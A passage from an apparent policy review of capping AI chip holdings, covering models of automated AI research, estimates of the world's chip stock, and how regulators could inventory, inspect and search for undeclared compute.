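That knowledge can create its own overhang. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms are useful only to developers with enough training compute to exploit them. In this model, if algorithms improved ninefold under a run limit, capabilities would not change until the limit ended. A ninefold increase in training compute would then raise them 81-fold instead of ninefold. A cap on holdings would reduce this hidden progress by restricting the experiments that produce it.

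This matters only if the limit ends abruptly or someone evades it. A court could strike it down, or a government could panic about a rival and repeal it. AI Impacts suggests that designers of a limit should plan for what follows it, perhaps by raising it gradually.

### Models of automated research

A cap on holdings would fix the number of chips, but AI systems could still improve the algorithms that run on them. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who would improve the algorithms again. Progress could speed up without more chips if this loop were strong enough, but the loop would fade if the researchers kept running out of compute for experiments.

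Whitfill and Wu express the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is above 1, research labour and compute are substitutes, and enough AI researchers can make up for scarce experiments by choosing and designing them better. When σ is below 1, the two are complements, and extra researchers have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

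The condition for explosive progress with a fixed number of chips depends heavily on whether the inputs are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, explosive progress requires φ + λ > 1, where φ describes whether proportional improvements become easier or harder to find as algorithms get better (below 1, they get harder). Whitfill and Wu consider that possible, on mixed evidence. If the inputs are complements, it requires φ > 1, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible because even a team of human researchers of constant size would then produce an explosion.

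A cap on holdings is most effective if compute and labour are complements. If they are substitutes, the cap leaves a developer with fewer AI researchers at the start and probably delays the acceleration, but may not prevent it.

A run limit without a cap on holdings could help a developer by easing the shortage of experiments that would otherwise slow automated research. In their second version of the model, Whitfill and Wu count the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is proportional to its research compute divided by the compute of its training runs. Normally both grow, so experiments remain scarce. If a limit stops training runs from growing, a company that triples its research compute can do three times as many full-scale experiments. This is compatible with Chan and colleagues' finding that the available data suggest software alone can't produce an explosion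 if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest runs grow. If the largest runs can't grow, that obstacle may disappear.

Other models show more acceleration. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of the returns to research effort between 1.2 and 1.9, where anything above 1 means acceleration after full automation. If returns stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast within about 1.5 years. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate fully automated software research with 5% automation in other sectors in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* and find that it leads to explosive growth within six years. This result holds despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. But their model includes a loop in which higher output pays for more research, and a binding cap would stop developers from spending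 that money on chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) doesn't settle how much acceleration to expect, because its model leaves out bottlenecks in training and experiment compute.

The AI Futures Project has modelled a policy closer to a cap. One of its August 2026 proposals would have US developers, once they reach Automated Coder, reserve most of their compute for serving customers and for published safety research, leaving only 5% for improving capabilities. The group assumes that the safety research would contribute as much to capabilities as another 5% of compute, so capability research would in effect run on 10% of a developer's compute.

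In the group's model, this would add time mostly at relatively low capability levels. The group would prefer the delay to come later, when it expects both the risk and the value of extra time to be greater. Its alternative is to bar companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finished training, which adds less time early on and more at high capability levels. The group didn't model a cap on holdings fixed in H100-equivalents, which, unlike both of these measures, would tighten over time compared with what a developer would otherwise have bought.

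### What the measurements show

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ. They collected estimates of staff, wages and compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how the mix of inputs changed as compute became cheaper relative to researchers. Compute per employee rose enormously which, taken at face value, gives a σ of about 2.6, so the inputs are substitutes. When they instead count near-frontier experiments, which became more expensive as training runs grew, σ is about −0.1. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

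The data aren't enough to decide between the two. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction doesn't affect their estimates, but a change in it over time would, and could badly distort the second result. To improve the evidence with little effort, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

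Cunningham and colleagues combine measurements with a model to ask whether AI has already begun to accelerate its own progress. They define self-sustaining acceleration as a speed-up that needs no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. A cap on holdings would create roughly those conditions, so their threshold indicates when a cap would stop being enough. It requires three quantities to multiply to more than 1:

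- the return to research, which is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. They use 1, since each has roughly tripled every year.
- the effect of better algorithms on capability, which they put at 6.5 index points for each unit of growth (a factor of about 2.7).
- the increase in research effort that one more index point brings.

The productivity gain per point must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. The paper estimates the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this comes to about 9% a point. In the paper's view, the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the true gain further below the threshold, but the gain per point is rising.

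The comparison is sensitive to the assumed growth in algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate in which efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With only that change, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would exceed it. In a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say a rapid, extended acceleration can't be ruled out.

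Direct measurements of progress don't clearly show an acceleration. The Institute for Progress reports that Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, although Anthropic's own results suggest that its Mythos models started a faster trend. Meanwhile, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to December 2025. Perhaps each stage requires much more compute than the last, so developers need growing holdings just to keep the same pace. A cap would then slow them even if AI never accelerated its own development. But OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve users, and one company's trend isn't enough to separate the effect of chips from that of other changes.

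Comparing companies gives limited evidence of how the size of a holding affects the speed of moving between stages, because the leading developers' holdings vary fairly little. Epoch AI's central estimates for five leading US developers at the end of 2025 range from 615,000 H100-equivalents at SpaceXAI to 1.74 million at OpenAI, a difference of less than threefold.

### The short Chinese lag

Chinese developers provide the best evidence that chips matter less than the models imply. MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute in a year and Z.ai spent $216 million, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024. Yet the AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China in raw capabilities at about four to eight months. If speed were proportional to compute, companies spending about a twenty-fifth as much should have fallen much further behind.

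Part of the explanation is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Followers can also copy published methods, or save effort because they know that something works. In the simple model above, these shortcuts reduce W for the follower, because the leader has already run the failed experiments. If so, followers should spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax does, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

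Rented compute makes it hard to measure the difference in chips between companies. MiniMax gets all of its R&D compute from cloud services, and Z.ai appears to rely mainly on outside providers. Counting only the chips these companies own would make them look far more efficient than they are. Z.ai's published spending, in turn, leaves out research done on the company's own hardware.

The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if US developers halted. If China is four to eight months behind, it would be progressing at between one-third and two-thirds of the current pace. This estimate is forecasters' judgement rather than a measurement, but it shows why the short lag is weak evidence against a cap. Followers with few chips can stay close behind a leader with many by copying it, and a cap that slowed the leader would leave them with less to copy.

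## Drawing up the first inventory of existing chips

Regulators can't apply a cap on holdings, or draw a sample for inspection, until they have a list of who holds which chips. They could record new chips at the factory, but they have to list the millions already in data centres from what owners say they have and what sellers say they sold.

Scher and colleagues divide the work between domestic authorities and foreign governments. Domestic authorities look for the chips in their own country, where they can compel owners and sellers to answer questions. Foreign governments then check that the domestic authorities haven't missed or hidden any chips. The foreign governments' job is harder because the state that supplies the list may be the one hiding chips.

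### What owners would declare

Scher and colleagues would first legally require everyone who holds more than 16 H100-equivalents to report them to the domestic authorities. They don't think a voluntary scheme could work, because some owners would refuse to take part and the US and China would each assume the other was holding chips back. They would also offer owners something in return. A government could buy chips outright, or let owners keep them in a monitored facility with subsidised electricity. It could also buy broken chips cheaply and destroy them, so that nobody repairs them for use elsewhere.

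Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes a system of chip declarations modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation system, under which states declare the amount and location of all nuclear material on their territory. Each state would give an international organisation the location, technical specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip, and would also report the machines that make chips. Baker describes this system to show that accounting for chips is feasible, but does not recommend it.

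An inventory meant to support a cap on holdings has to link each chip to the entity that held it on a particular day.

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Matches one entry to one physical chip, and exposes a chip that two owners both claim |
| Model | Gives the official rating, from which regulators calculate TPP and H100-equivalents |
| Site | Tells inspectors where to go, down to the room and rack in a large building |
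| Owner | Allows a match against sales records |
| User | Names whoever runs work on the chip, often a tenant and not the owner |
| Date | Fixes the day on which the entry was true |

Everyone should declare their chips as of the same date, because chips sold between two declaration dates can be counted twice or missed. Suppose a seller declares its chips as of 1 March, sells a thousand of them on 15 March, and the buyer declares as of 1 April. Those thousand chips are counted twice. If the buyer's and seller's declaration dates are swapped, the chips aren't counted at all.

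### Two attempts at compulsory declaration

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the US Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The provisional definition covered machines in a single data centre, joined by links faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. The order didn't specify a precision, so the threshold was about 50,000 H100s counting 8-bit operations, or about 100,000 counting 16-bit operations.

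On the 8-bit reading and at 50% utilisation, a cluster at that threshold would take about 230 days to reach 10^27 FLOP, so the duty would have covered many of the clusters relevant to the highest proposed limits. The same cluster would reach 10^24 FLOP in under six hours. An owner with ten clusters of 40,000 H100s in ten unconnected data centres would have had nothing to report. The duty ended when President Trump revoked the order.

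Malaysia is planning a disclosure requirement for a different purpose, to stop chips from leaking to China. Its trade minister said in an interview reported by Fortune (2025) that the US had asked the country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. On 12 November 2026 a later trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that data centres would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. According to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure*, he said that some parties had rented space in local data centres, imported GPUs and re-exported them. The government also wants to know who operates each data centre and where it is. It has approved 117 projects, of which 55 are running.

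US policy gives countries like Malaysia a reason to collect such data. A US rule of November 2026 requires a licence for chips bound for Malaysia and four other countries, but The Vanguard USA reports that the rule exempts companies headquartered in the US that meet reporting requirements.

The Malaysian duty isn't yet law. The government expects to introduce a bill in Parliament in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*, and the duty will cover only GPUs subject to US export controls. That would leave out Chinese-made chips such as Huawei's, unless US controls also apply to them.

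A count of imports also differs from a count of holdings, because it misses chips that arrived before the duty began and still includes chips that someone re-exported without reporting it. The number of GPUs alone isn't enough to calculate their computing rate, and the minister did not say whether operators would have to give models and serial numbers.

Electricity figures can't fill that gap. The 10 megawatts that could supply about 7,000 H100s could also supply half as many B300s, since Epoch AI rates a B300 at twice the power of an H100. Epoch counts 100,000 chips of the B300's generation as about 250,000 H100-equivalents, so the B300s would have about 25% more computing power than the H100s for the same electricity reading. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* raises two further problems: real power draw varies, and the plan lacks physical audits.

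The user field may be the hardest to fill. The Malaysian ministry told journalists that it didn't yet have details of data centres' customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Straits Times that this was understandable because operators had never had to disclose their customers and confidentiality agreements bind most of them. A colocation operator, which provides the building and power for other companies' machines, may not know who ultimately uses the chips.

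### Matching declarations to sales records

An owner who wants to hide chips will leave them out of the declaration, so regulators need a second source that the owner doesn't control. Scher and colleagues would use sales records from chip designers (Nvidia, AMD, Huawei and startups such as Cerebras), server makers (such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo) and distributors. All three are necessary because a designer often doesn't sell to the final owner. Nvidia, for example, delivers many of its chips to server makers, and its delivery records may name only the server maker.

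Scher and colleagues suggest going back "the previous few years", which covers most of the world's stock because it has grown so quickly. At the 3.3-fold annual growth mentioned earlier, about 97% of today's computing capacity is less than three years old. If the stock is 20 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 3% is still more than 500,000. Scher and colleagues say the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

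With both sets of records, the authorities can compare the chips owners should have with the chips they declare. The figures below are invented and assume a country where all owners declare their holdings as of the same day.

| Step | Chips |
|---|---|
| Delivered to buyers in the country, from sales records | 500,000 |
| Less documented resale abroad | −20,000 |
| Less certified destruction | −10,000 |
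| Less unsold stock at distributors, declared separately | −15,000 |
| Expected in owners' declarations | 455,000 |
| Actually declared | 448,000 |
| Unexplained | 7,000 |

The shortfall is only 1.5%, but if the missing chips are H100s in one place, they could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about 40 hours.

Totals can also agree when the records are wrong. If one owner hides 5,000 chips and another declares 5,000 that it smuggled in, the two errors cancel. Matching sales records to declarations by chip identifier avoids this. It shows which chips were sold but not declared, which were declared but have no recorded sale, and which were declared twice. Investigators can ask the last known buyer of each undeclared chip where it went. Chips with no recorded sale point to a seller or import route that the authorities didn't know about.

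Matching works best for large holdings. Scher and colleagues rate sales records as very useful to domestic authorities for clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents or more, but only somewhat useful for clusters of 100 or 16. A large buyer deals with a few big suppliers, while a small batch of chips may pass through several resellers, any of which might keep poor records.

For checks between countries, Scher and colleagues think inspectors could examine samples of the sales data instead of all of it, which would protect commercial secrets. They argue that the records give some assurance even against secret state projects, since a classified programme probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. This argument is more convincing when the seller is foreign. The US can check what Nvidia and its server makers shipped to China, but Huawei answers to the Chinese government, so foreign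 inspectors would need some independent evidence of how many chips it had made before they could rely on its sales figures.

### How much is already public

Epoch AI's estimates show how much of this outsiders can do without legal powers. Koopmanschap and Barten, writing in July 2026, cite an Epoch total of 20.2 million, of which Epoch had traced 15.7 million to named companies and 1.12 million to China as a whole. The other 3.36 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

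Koopmanschap and Barten describe these figures as counts of chips, but they are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Google about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world total, and Chinese companies just over 5%. Both shares fit a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* quotes Epoch's total in that unit. The number of physical chips can be very different. Epoch estimates that CoreWeave was running about 497,000 physical GPUs at the end of 2025, equivalent to 781,000 H100s. An authority that read the 20.2 million total as a count of chips would therefore expect the wrong number of serial numbers.

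The total also goes out of date quickly. It matches Epoch's estimates for the end of 2025, and if capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would pass 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. In January 2026 Epoch had put world capacity at just over 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

Epoch relies mostly on financial data. It estimates how many chips each designer has sold from the designer's revenue and reported average prices, then divides the chips among owners. For example, analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for about 19% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024. Data-centre products made up about 88% of Nvidia's total revenue, so Microsoft's share of data-centre sales was about 21%. Epoch applies that share to Nvidia's sales of AI chips outside China, and raises the result by 3% to 6% because the largest customers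 pay less per chip.

Epoch then checks its estimate against other evidence. If Meta had kept its 2024 share of Nvidia's sales, the share of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen in 2025, even though Meta was spending heavily on AI. Epoch found this implausible and raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's sales from about 11% to about 13%. Such adjustments are sensible, but they are judgements, and a company could reasonably dispute its figure.

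Epoch runs each model many times with different assumptions and reports the median, along with a range that leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of results. Even a little disclosure can narrow this range considerably. For Google's own TPU chips, the range is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a width of about 35% of the median. For CoreWeave's running chips, it is 758,000 to 805,000, a width of about 6%. CoreWeave told investors how many GPUs it had at the end of 2024 and has published its power capacity every quarter since. Epoch could also test the CoreWeave estimate against the company's accounts. Its model implied 2025 revenue of $4.93 billion, and the actual figure was $5.1 billion.

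Some errors fall outside these ranges. Epoch counts a chip as sold when the designer delivers it to its immediate customer, which can be weeks or months before the chip is running in a data centre. Its ownership totals leave out Nvidia's own inventory, worth $21 billion at the end of 2025. Epoch separately estimates that 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. It assumes that none of those chips came from sales it has credited to the largest US companies.

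Public information is good on chip owners, fair on models and poor on the other fields a usable record needs. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has identified facilities housing only 15% of the total, though it looked only for large ones. Epoch's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) offers the ownership data as a free download but doesn't cover who uses the chips. No outsider has a list of serial numbers. Still, an authority could use estimates like these from the first day to spot a large owner whose declaration was far too low.

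### Inspecting a random sample

Sales records make it hard for an owner to hide that it has diverted chips. If the owner leaves the chips off its declaration, the records show that they are missing, but if it declares them, an inspector can ask to see them and find that they aren't in the building.

Inspectors don't need to see every chip, because the sampling arithmetic for spotting forbidden runs also works for false entries. If a share f of the entries is false and an inspector checks n entries at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry is about

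1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose an owner declares 100,000 chips at one site but has moved 500 of them elsewhere, so f is 0.5%. The inspector picks 600 serial numbers at random and asks the operator to produce each chip. The chance that the sample includes none of the 500 missing chips is 0.995^600, or about 5%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of detecting that chips are missing by checking 0.6% of the declared total. The next table shows how the work grows as the number of missing chips falls.

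| Chips missing from a declared 100,000 | Checks for a 90% chance | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 230 | 300 |
| 500 | 460 | 600 |
| 100 | 2,300 | 3,000 |
| 16 | 14,400 | 18,700 |

The formula slightly overstates the number of checks needed because it allows an inspector to pick the same chip twice. Without repeats, finding one of 16 missing chips with 95% confidence still takes about 17,100 checks, or a sixth of the chips at the site.

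Baker applies the same arithmetic to the whole world. If a serious violation requires 100,000 chips out of a stock of 2.5 billion, a 90% chance of detecting it takes about 58,000 checks a year, rising to about 580,000 if the violation requires only 10,000 chips. Baker estimates that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) examine about 140,000 items a year. Baker calls these calculations rough, but they suggest that the workload is manageable when a violation requires thousands of chips.

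Sampling alone can't enforce a threshold as low as MIRI's 16 chips. To have a 90% chance of noticing that 16 chips were missing from a world stock of 20 million, inspectors would have to check about 2.9 million. Sampling would have to be combined with cameras or seals that reveal when someone removes a chip.

The formula also assumes that the checks are independent, and inspectors could easily break this assumption. Many servers hold eight chips, so an inspector might save time by opening 75 servers and reading all eight serial numbers in each, which also makes 600 checks. But if the owner removed whole servers, each server opened counts as only one independent check, and the chance of detection falls from 95% to about 31%.

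An operator could also claim that it shipped a missing chip that morning. Baker suggests requiring facilities to keep chips for a minimum period between receiving and shipping them, so that inspectors always have time to see them. Inspectors would visit at random times and at short notice. Clerical errors can also make chips appear to be missing. If clerks mistype one serial number in 200, a sample of 600 will contain about three errors even at a site where every chip is present. Inspectors need a procedure for resolving these errors before anyone makes an accusation.

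To catch chips that an owner left off the list, Baker adds inspections that start from the building rather than from the list. Inspectors count the chips in the server rooms and check whether the identifiers of a sample are on the list. They also visit rooms that supposedly hold no chips, compare the building with its declared layout, and watch the exits in case staff move chips out before inspectors reach them.

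The nuclear record suggests that a well-inspected chip inventory is likely to be reliable about the sites it lists, and that finding unlisted sites takes a separate search. Baker found no known case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the IAEA's full safeguards. However, the same system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

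### Registering the largest clusters first

Scher and colleagues would register clusters from largest to smallest, because the largest can exceed a limit soonest and are the easiest to find. The last column below shows how long a cluster at the bottom of each size band would take to reach 10^24 FLOP, on their assumptions.

| Clusters larger than (H100-equivalents) | Registered by | Time for the smallest to reach 10^24 FLOP |
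|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

On the first day, domestic and international staff would go to the major data centres to stop anyone from removing chips, and everyone above the 16-chip threshold would have to start declaring their chips. By Day 10, the authorities would be working through sales records and interviewing people who build and maintain data centres. By Day 100, they would be moving clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips into secure facilities, with international inspectors accompanying the major transfers. The last and slowest stage covers clusters of 16 to 100 chips. Scher and colleagues assume that a small number of clusters hold most of the world's chips, so most chips would be registered within days even though most clusters would not.

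Each deadline falls at about the time the smallest cluster in the band could finish a forbidden run begun on the first day. Larger clusters in the band could finish sooner. One of 5,000 H100-equivalents would need only 2.3 days but might not be registered until Day 10. Scher and colleagues partly address this by expecting governments to be tracking clusters above 1,000 before the agreement takes effect. That doesn't help with a cluster of 900, which could finish in 13 days but might not be registered until Day 100. The authorities could reduce the gap by ignoring the bands and always registering next the largest cluster known from declarations and sales records.

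## Searching for chips that were not declared

Sales records can show that chips are missing, but not where they are. To find them, searchers need other evidence, such as a building with far more cooling equipment than a building its size would normally need, or an account from a former employee. Smaller sites leave less evidence, so every search will miss sites below a certain size.

### What each method relies on

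*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts verification methods by whose cooperation they need. Governments can use some methods on their own, while others work only if the suspected state lets inspectors in. A few, such as having chips report their own location, depend on rules for hardware makers. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips are secure enough for these methods (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2025).

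| Method | Signal | Cooperation needed from the state being checked |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Cooling equipment, generators, substations, heat | None |
| Aerial images | The same features in finer detail | Access to its airspace |
| Electricity records | A large load that hardly varies between day and night | Access to utilities' data, unless spies obtain it |
| Building permits and company documents | Addresses and construction plans | None if the documents are public |
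| Intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages, data from hacked computers | None |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from insiders | None to receive a report, but some to meet staff regularly |
| Interviews | Admissions and inconsistent answers | Access to staff |
| Challenge inspections | The chips themselves | Entry to the site at short notice |

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its survey of large data centres explains that cooling equipment, backup generators and substations distinguish an AI data centre from other large buildings in satellite images. A series of images also shows when builders cleared the land and put the roof on. Infrared images can help too, because chips that run constantly can keep a building within a narrow temperature range all day, according to Scher and Thiergart. But they think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, and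 may not always distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings. The images can therefore identify only possible AI data centres, which would need further investigation. The IAEA already uses satellite images in this way, to evaluate what states have told it about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections.

Aircraft can photograph details a few centimetres across, from the side as well as from above. But the photographs show only the outside of the building, and a state can refuse to allow the flights.

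Electricity records are useful because data centres, unlike most commercial buildings, don't use much less power at night. But the same is true of smelters, paper mills and cold-storage warehouses. Koopmanschap and Barten say that power monitoring requires the cooperation of utilities, while Wasil and colleagues class it as something a government can do alone, partly because spies could obtain grid data. Both may be right, but an agreement can't count on spies getting the records for every region that matters. Utility records also leave out any power that a site generates for itself.

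Documents are most useful for finding data centres that nobody is trying to hide. Epoch AI uses AI tools to search for texts that mention a data centre, and a permit often gives Epoch a more precise address than it had before. Even in the US, this search misses some sites. 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that some data centres are too obscure to appear in news, rumours or existing databases, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute. A state that wanted to hide a site would also control the permits for it.

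### People who know about a hidden site

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, relies more on people than on images to reveal undeclared chips. Large AI projects need a lot of staff. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini lists 1,254, and these lists probably leave out the people who build and maintain the data centres.

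Suppose each person who knew about a forbidden project had a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report would be about 94% if 287 people knew and 18% if 20 did. A state that wanted to keep a secret would therefore involve as few people as possible and choose them carefully. Baker and colleagues recognise this as the main weakness of this approach, and add that AI may reduce the number of staff a project needs.

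Rewards could make people more likely to report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues describe a 2016 case in which three people earned $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch. But a reward doesn't protect someone whose government reads their messages. Both groups of researchers therefore suggest regular face-to-face meetings between staff and inspectors, so that nobody has to risk making contact. These meetings need the state's consent, whereas a foreign government can accept a tip without it.

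Inspectors can use the same meetings to interview employees. An employee who would never choose to report a violation might still contradict a colleague about what a building is for. Inspectors would have to keep to a narrow, agreed set of questions, or the state would suspect them of collecting commercial and military secrets.

Intelligence agencies can search for undeclared chips without a country's consent, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them instead of discovering the violations itself. Countries with weak agencies could rely on those of stronger ones. Baker and colleagues suggest that a third country might trust the US to watch China, and China to watch the US, because each has its own reasons to look closely. Intercepting network traffic may reveal little, because the distinctive traffic of a training run passes between chips inside the data centre, and Koopmanschap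 and Barten expect only a weak signal outside it.

### Challenge inspections

In a challenge inspection, inspectors who suspect a violation visit a site the state has not declared, or check something at a declared one. Six of the eight plans Koopmanschap and Barten compared include such inspections. They are the only method in the table that can directly establish whether a site holds undeclared chips, since inspectors can go inside and look.

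They are no use for finding the site. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors must first learn where to go from satellite images, public information or some other source. The number of places they would have to visit depends on the size of facility they are looking for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, with a 70% chance that the true number lies in that range, although they think it is probably an undercount. A hundred teams that each inspected one site a day could visit all 1,325 in two weeks. The same source estimates 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, which could take the teams most of a year. If the hidden site might not look like a data centre, and could be any commercial building with a similar electricity bill, there are millions of candidates in the US alone.

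A state might also refuse to let inspectors in. The refusal would be suspicious, but the building might contain a military secret unrelated to AI. An agreement should therefore specify how quickly a state must admit inspectors, what it may conceal from them, and what happens if it refuses.

### How visibility falls with size

Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, asked in July 2026 how small a facility could be before each method failed. Existing plans had paid little attention to this question. Two of the eight plans they compared, those by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre, include none of the methods that Koopmanschap and Barten list for detecting hidden chips.

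Their answer depends mostly on cooling, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat that the building has to remove.

| Facility (H100-equivalents) | Continuous power | Cooling equipment | Prospects if nobody is hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | Detectable |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or water-cooled chillers, on a small building | Mostly detectable, mainly by satellite |
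| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Much harder to distinguish |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No distinctive appearance or power use |

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in about 2,000 square metres. Its cooling equipment is economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts and is normally found at much larger buildings. In the US, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of the rest. A row of cooling towers beside a small building is therefore unusual enough to justify a closer look.

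A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents has no cooling towers. Suppliers' standard designs for this size, about 1 megawatt, use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or the ground that many other buildings also have. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container and uses a type of air conditioning found on 43% of US commercial buildings.

Electricity use also becomes less informative as sites get smaller, but it is ambiguous even for the largest ones. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. On the grid, a mine of that size would look much like an AI data centre with tens of thousands of chips.

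Sensors on the ground can pick up noise, electromagnetic emissions, or vibrations from compressors and fans. They might be especially useful for underground sites, but someone has to place them close by, so Koopmanschap and Barten treat them as a way to confirm a suspicion.

The 10,000 figure also assumes about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, less than the 1.4 kilowatts that an H100 needs with overheads. Detection relies on heat and electricity use, so the detection limit is best measured in megawatts, and more computing power will fit below it as chips become more efficient.

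### The test behind the 10-megawatt figure

The evidence that satellites can detect data centres as small as 10 megawatts comes mainly from one test. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier to recognise data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

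The classifier missed every facility below 10 megawatts, so the sample must have included only those four at that size. Four is too few to show that detection is hopeless for small facilities, because a method that found half of them would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The largest miss was 3.2 megawatts, so the test did not cover facilities between that size and 10 megawatts. Detection could start to fail anywhere in that range, and the cooling equipment gives some reason to expect that point to be above 5 megawatts.

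Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centres. If it wrongly flagged 1% of them, a search covering a million would produce 10,000 false leads. Finding a data centre somewhere in a country is also harder than recognising one in a picture. Epoch AI's remark about obscure sites below 100 megawatts suggests that searchers can overlook facilities many times larger than the smallest ones the classifier recognised.

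Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10,000 figure is based on a single piece of open research. They say this research shows that detection is possible at that scale, but does not establish the smallest facility that searchers could find. More effort might reveal smaller facilities, and intelligence agencies may have abilities that nobody has published.

### How much could be hidden

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the facility. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think that sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out. Each physical method relies on a feature that distinguishes the site from its surroundings, and an owner with enough money and time can make that feature less distinctive. They expect this to be difficult at 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they list deliberate concealment among the things they have not investigated enough, so the range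 is a judgement about what remains possible rather than a measurement.

After considering buildings, Koopmanschap and Barten use chip production to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Of Epoch AI's total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, about 4.5 million had no named company as their owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could probably trace much of this remainder too. That would leave roughly a million unaccounted for, which would be the upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

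This is a loose limit. The reduction from 4.5 million to about one million is their estimate of what further work would find, and nobody has done that work. The calculation also treats chips with known owners as impossible to hide, although Epoch AI traces owners largely through financial data, which doesn't show where the chips are. A company could have moved or resold some of them. The limit would also rise with the world's stock of chips if the unaccounted-for share stayed the same.

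The limit is more useful when combined with physical detection. A million H100-equivalents in one place would draw about a gigawatt, a hundred times the 10-megawatt level at which satellite detection weakens. Keeping every site below that level would take at least a hundred sites, each with its own building, power supply and staff, and each extra site would increase the chance that someone notices.

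MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that a combination of methods makes it "highly unlikely" that a training run spread across many places could stay secret. Baker and colleagues, however, expect training across many small clusters to make inspections for undeclared sites less effective, although tracking chips and listening to whistleblowers could still work.

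### Combining methods

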